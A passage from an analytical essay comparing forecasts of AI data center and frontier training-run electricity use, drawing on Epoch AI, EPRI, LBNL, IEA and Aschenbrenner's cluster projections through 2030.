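Estimates for planned sites are similar but less reliable. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas and OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates each come to about 0.5 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, but these figures combine Epoch AI's computing estimates from June 2026 with its power estimates from September, and such estimates can change a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a 39% cut in one site's projected computing capacity, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, after a reduction in the expected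 number of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips there.

### The largest cluster's share of AI computing

Epoch AI estimates worldwide AI capacity at 30 GW for the end of 2025. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use the equivalent of 6.2% of US electricity production (30 × 8.76 ÷ 4,250). At an average of 70% power, it would use 4.3%. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was 5%. EPRI and Epoch AI had assumed 10 GW for 2025 in their August paper.

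New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had 626 MW of IT power, or about 0.75 GW in total. That was 2.5% of the 30 GW, compared with the 21% that Aschenbrenner's tables imply for 2030. A 100 GW cluster would therefore require the total to keep growing and computing to become far more concentrated.

### Training runs and sites

Comparing whole sites with Aschenbrenner's cluster probably makes his 2026 forecast look more accurate than it was, since a site may not be devoted to one training run. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Amazon reportedly designed New Carlisle to support one enormous run, but may use it for smaller models or inference instead.

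At the growth rates in the EPRI paper, the largest run would draw 0.4–0.7 GW at the end of 2026 (0.08 GW × 2.2² to 0.08 GW × 2.9²), between a third and just over half of New Carlisle's total power. If this forecast is right, Aschenbrenner's 1 GW was too high for a single run even in 2026.

A training run that spans several sites can use more power than any one of them. Google DeepMind has already trained Gemini models across data centers in different metropolitan areas. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, each needing about 0.8 GW, which is less than New Carlisle has now.

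When a training run is split across several sites, they have to exchange updates to the model throughout training. Longer distances add delays, which make training less efficient, and the connections require a lot of optical fiber. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. But Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need networked clusters of 5 GW by 2027. It gave no concrete plan for building one.

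Epoch AI projects that the US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, will together exceed 9 GW by 2029. This makes Aschenbrenner's projection for 2028 harder to dismiss, because connecting all of the sites for one run would give OpenAI a cluster nearly as large as the one he projected, about a year late. However, OpenAI would have to stop using those sites to serve customers, so a run on that scale is unlikely.

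### A national project

The best case for a much larger cluster involves the government. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a US project that would pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of national output as the Apollo program did at its peak. That share, 0.8%, is about $244 billion a year.

Berg and Ho estimated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. They calculated that the project's 27 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as in Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2028, would need 7.4 GW. That is 65 TWh over a full year, or 1.5% of US electricity production.

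They did not think power would hold the project back. Developers already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to secure equipment and electricity.

The power estimate now looks too low. It assumes 0.27 kW per H100-equivalent, but the most efficient sites of 2026 need about 1 kW. At 1 kW, the project would draw 27 GW, or 5.6% of US production, and the planned gas plants could supply only a third of that.

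Money would no longer be the project's main advantage either. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026, about $700 billion by the IEA's estimate, is already almost three times the $244 billion. A government could instead help by combining the country's computing resources. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which on its own would move progress forward by about a year.

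Berg and Ho were not predicting such a project, and they name several obstacles. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start one, but the war could also cut off its supply of chips. Developers also need time for trial runs before scaling up a thousandfold, however many chips they have.

A four- to fivefold increase from the 4–16 GW forecast for 2030 gives 16–80 GW. Even the top of that range is below 100 GW, though it is well above the 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI thought all US AI computing might need that year.

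## What all US data centers are projected to use, and how much of it is training

The most detailed forecasts of electricity use cover all US data centers. Estimating how much of that electricity will go to training also requires estimates of AI's share of the total and training's share of AI's use.

LBNL, EPRI and the IEA project that US data centers will use between 380 and 843 TWh in 2030, two to more than four times as much as in 2024. The last column of the table shows each projection as a share of LBNL's national total of 5,500 TWh.

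| Projection for 2030 | What it counts | TWh | Published share | Share of 5,500 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL, reference case | Chips and servers shipped | 649 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| LBNL, full range | Chips and servers shipped | 521–843 | 9.5–15.3% | 9.5–15.3% |
| EPRI, low | Most projects under construction, 25% of those in advanced planning | 380 | 9% | 6.9% |
| EPRI, medium | All under construction, 75% in advanced planning, 10% in early planning | – | 13% | – |
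| EPRI, high | All under construction or in advanced planning, 30% in early planning | 790 | 17% | 14.4% |
| IEA, base case | Servers shipped | 426 | – | 7.7% |

### Counting chips and counting projects

LBNL builds its estimate from equipment. Smith and colleagues take market researchers' figures for the chips and servers shipped each year, work out how many are still running, and calculate:

electricity = equipment installed × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

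The US had 4.2 million servers with AI chips in 2024. LBNL expects nearly 19 million in 2030, which would be almost 40% of all servers.

LBNL then changes its assumptions one at a time. Data centers would use 578 TWh in 2030 with 15% fewer AI chips, 590 TWh if AI servers last four years instead of five, and 782 TWh if inference servers are busier and idle at higher power. The full range of 521–843 TWh comes from combining all the low assumptions or all the high ones. Smith and colleagues call these combinations a "stress test" because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

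EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) bases its projections on state-level data on data centers that are operating, under construction or announced. Its three scenarios differ in how many of the unfinished projects open by 2030, so the range mostly reflects uncertainty about construction.

The IEA applies LBNL's method to the whole world and then divides the equipment among regions. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report, projected that US data centers would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. The 2026 update, *Key questions on energy and AI*, barely changed this projection. It puts US consumption at 183 TWh in 2024, 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030.

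### Why LBNL and the IEA disagree

LBNL's reference case is 223 TWh above the IEA's projection, although the two share a method. Part of the gap comes from cooling and electrical losses, because LBNL expects an average PUE of 1.36 in 2030 and the IEA expects 1.23. With the IEA's PUE, LBNL's total would be 587 TWh (649 ÷ 1.36 × 1.23), about 60 TWh lower.

In LBNL's reference case, AI servers use 357 TWh, or 55% of US data center electricity. That excludes their cooling, and multiplying by LBNL's PUE of 1.136 for AI facilities gives 406 TWh. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centers worldwide will use about 465 TWh. These figures could both be right only if the US had almost 90% of the world's AI computing, or if much of the AI equipment were in data centers that the IEA does not class as AI-focused.

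Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different forecasts of chip shipments. Their own estimate is probably too high because they count all the custom AI chips designed by Google, Amazon and Meta as installed in the US. These made up 27% of the AI chips in LBNL's 2024 data. LBNL's data supplier gives the same number of them for the US as for the world, and Smith and colleagues had no data on how many go abroad. They point out that Google sells computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The 578 TWh scenario includes 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds, partly to correct for this.

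The IEA's projection for the US looks more likely to be too low than too high. It implies that data center consumption will grow by about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030, after growing by 22% in 2025. LBNL also estimates 22% growth for 2025, but expects 29% in 2026. The IEA kept its projection low because of shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. But growth would have to slow almost immediately, while technology companies are sharply increasing their spending.

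### Cryptocurrency and national totals

EPRI's estimate includes cryptocurrency mining and LBNL's does not, but this seems to make little difference. For 2024, EPRI estimates 177–192 TWh, no higher than LBNL's 192 TWh.

The divisor matters more. On EPRI's smaller national total of about 4,650 TWh, LBNL's upper bound would be 18% instead of 15.3%.

LBNL takes its projection of total US electricity consumption in 2030 from NERC. Smith and colleagues calculate that reaching this total would require consumption outside data centers to rise by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. According to EPRI, all US electricity demand grew by only 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. If consumption outside data centers grew at that rate, the 649 TWh that LBNL projects for data centers would be about 14% of the national total instead of 11.8%.

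### From data centers to AI

EPRI and Epoch AI estimate that US AI capacity could exceed 50 GW by 2030, not counting other data center uses. They compared projections based on chip deliveries, on the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure and on data center forecasts, and found broadly similar results.

Epoch AI says that 50 GW of data centers would approach 5% of US generating capacity. Their share of the electricity generated could be twice as large, because power plants produce much less over a year than they could at full capacity. Running at full power all year, the data centers would use 438 TWh, or 10.3% of the roughly 4,250 TWh generated around 2024. At an average of 70% power, they would use 307 TWh, or 7.2%.

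LBNL's forecast of 406 TWh for AI servers and their cooling falls between these two results. That is an average of 46 GW, but LBNL assumes that most AI servers are idle much of the time, so the equipment in its forecast could draw far more than 50 GW at once. The two forecasts agree fairly well on electricity use, although LBNL expects many more chips, each used less.

### Training's share of AI

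Estimates of how AI companies divide their computing differ widely. In August 2025, Epoch AI thought that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI power. Smith and colleagues use only two categories, training and inference. Based on information from the research firm Omdia, they assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030. If experiments count as training, Epoch AI's split implies a training share of about two thirds, roughly twice Smith and colleagues' figure for 2024.

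Training's share will probably fall. Reasoning models do more computation for each answer. According to the IEA, AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text query. The IEA concludes that energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". An engineer also told LBNL that companies may move older training servers to less demanding clusters, where they stay in service longer.

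LBNL does not publish a figure for training, but its reference case is enough to calculate one:

649 TWh × 0.55 × 0.20 = 71 TWh

That is 1.3% of the 5,500 TWh that LBNL expects the country to use in 2030. Adding cooling and electrical losses raises the total to 81 TWh, or 1.5%.

The 20% is ambiguous, though. Smith and colleagues describe it as a share of the power that AI servers draw, but they use it to average the utilization of training and inference servers, which suggests a share of rated power. Training servers are busier, so they would then use more than 20% of the electricity. At LBNL's utilization rates, a training server averages 84% of its rated power and an inference server 36%, if a working server draws its full rating. Training's share of AI electricity becomes:

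(0.2 × 0.84) ÷ (0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.36) = 37%

The result does not depend much on the assumption about working servers. If they draw 70% of their rating, training still takes a third.

The table applies different splits to the 357 TWh that AI servers use in LBNL's reference case. The results are calculations from LBNL's figures, not published forecasts.

| Assumption for 2030 | AI servers' electricity used for training | Training servers | With cooling and losses | Share of US electricity, with cooling |
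|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training takes 20% of electricity | 20% | 71 TWh | 81 TWh | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI's 2025 split, training only | 33% | 119 TWh | 135 TWh | 2.5% |
| Training has 20% of rated power | 37% | 132 TWh | 149 TWh | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI's 2025 split, training and experiments | 67% | 238 TWh | 270 TWh | 4.9% |

The last row is probably too high for 2030, because inference would have to stay at a third of AI electricity while AI companies gain users and sell more agents. The estimate would also be lower if AI used less electricity overall. If US data centers used half of the 465 TWh that the IEA projects for AI-focused data centers worldwide, and 20% of that half went to training, training would use 47 TWh, or 0.8% of US electricity.

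### Room for the largest runs

These totals are hard to reconcile with the forecast of 4–16 GW for the largest single run. A 200-day run at that power would use 19–77 TWh. If all US training uses 81 TWh in 2030, a run at the bottom of the range would take almost a quarter of it. A run at the top would take 95%, leaving almost nothing for other developers or for the company's own smaller models.

If US training uses 149 TWh, the largest run would take between 13% of it and, at 16 GW, 52%. The low end would leave enough electricity for competitors' runs, and several companies now train frontier models at the same time. EPRI noted in its paper with Epoch AI that a few 4 GW training clusters would take a significant fraction of the 50 GW it projected for all US AI.

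So the forecasts are consistent only if the largest run is near 4 GW or if training keeps a larger share of AI electricity than LBNL assumes. The first seems somewhat more likely, since the 16 GW estimate does not account in detail for limits on power supply and the planned sites that Epoch AI tracks are growing more slowly than before. But Omdia's split is also weak evidence, because it is a market researcher's estimate for the whole industry and a few frontier developers could change it by building larger training clusters.

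### Speculative projects

Critics of high forecasts point out that developers never build many of the data centers they propose. In Texas, for example, the grid operator reported 63 GW of requests from large electricity users in December 2024, about three quarters of them from data centers. By January 2026 the requests had grown to more than 230 GW, in a state whose record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA concludes that such requests do not reliably indicate demand, because developers will complete only a limited and uncertain share of the projects.

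Some serious projects also fail. The IEA cites a Data Center Watch count of 20 US projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

Double counting is a serious problem for forecasts that add up connection requests, because a developer can ask several utilities to connect the same data center. LBNL and the IEA avoid this by counting equipment, since each chip goes to only one place. EPRI counts projects but leaves out most of those in early planning. Its high scenario could still overestimate demand, because it assumes that every project in advanced planning opens by 2030.

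Grid Strategies found that utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for roughly 90 GW of the 2025 figure. Utilities have probably overestimated demand, but subtracting the 25 GW that Grid Strategies considers excessive still leaves 65 GW. LBNL's reference case has average data center demand growing by 52 GW from 2024 to 2030 ((649 − 192) TWh ÷ 8.76), which is plausible beside a 65 GW rise in the peak.

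### Forecasts of chips and efficiency

Shipment forecasts have also been wrong. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of their suppliers' data and found that the number of AI chips forecast for 2030 had fallen by as much as half. Their estimate of actual consumption in 2024 was at the low end of the range LBNL had published that December, partly because companies had received fewer AI chips than the earlier data showed.

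Fewer chips do not necessarily mean less electricity. Revenue forecasts rose while unit forecasts fell because manufacturers are selling larger, more expensive chips that use more power. To allow for this, LBNL's forecast supplier counts future high-end chips in its forecasts as equivalents of one current model, Nvidia's B300. Smith and colleagues also warn that shipment forecasts are especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years covered by existing orders, so LBNL's 2030 projection relies mostly on sales that buyers have not yet agreed to.

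A second argument for lower forecasts is that more efficient computing could limit demand. EPRI acknowledges that efficiency has slowed the growth of computing's electricity use in the past. But EPRI's Tom Wilson said in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much more efficient server would have to spread very rapidly to make much difference by 2028, because companies plan their supply chains years ahead.

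Recent experience supports him. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than for any other technology it has studied. Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centers worldwide rose by 50% in 2025, because people used AI more, and for harder tasks, as computation became cheaper. Efficiency gains could still hold consumption down if demand for AI grew more slowly.

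### Signs that forecasts are too low

EPRI's 2026 projections for 2030 are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, Blanford and colleagues report, because developers announced and started so many projects in the 18 months before the update. The projects under construction are better evidence of future demand than the announcements, since critics would also expect announcements to surge in a speculative boom.

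The estimate that US AI capacity will reach 50 GW by 2030 probably started from too low a figure. It assumed 5 GW in 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated worldwide capacity at 30 GW by the end of that year. If half of that was in the US, the country already had 15 GW and would need little more than a threefold increase to reach 50 GW, rather than a tenfold one.

The IEA, by contrast, has lowered its highest projection for worldwide data center consumption in 2030. In the highest scenario of its 2025 report, consumption tripled by 2030. In the update's highest scenario, it reaches 1,008 TWh, about 2.4 times the 2024 level and 7% above the central projection.

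The least certain number in LBNL's forecast is the utilization of inference servers. Smith and colleagues assumed 40% in their previous report and halved it to 20% on the advice of industry experts. At 40%, an inference server would average 52% of its rated power instead of 36%, so it would use 44% more electricity.

Agents are a reason to think that 20% is too low. LBNL's experts based their advice on people using AI at certain times of day, but the IEA points out that agents can work for hours without anyone waiting for them. Companies could schedule some of that work for quiet periods, and the same servers would then use more electricity. Training would use as much electricity as before, so its share of the total would fall.
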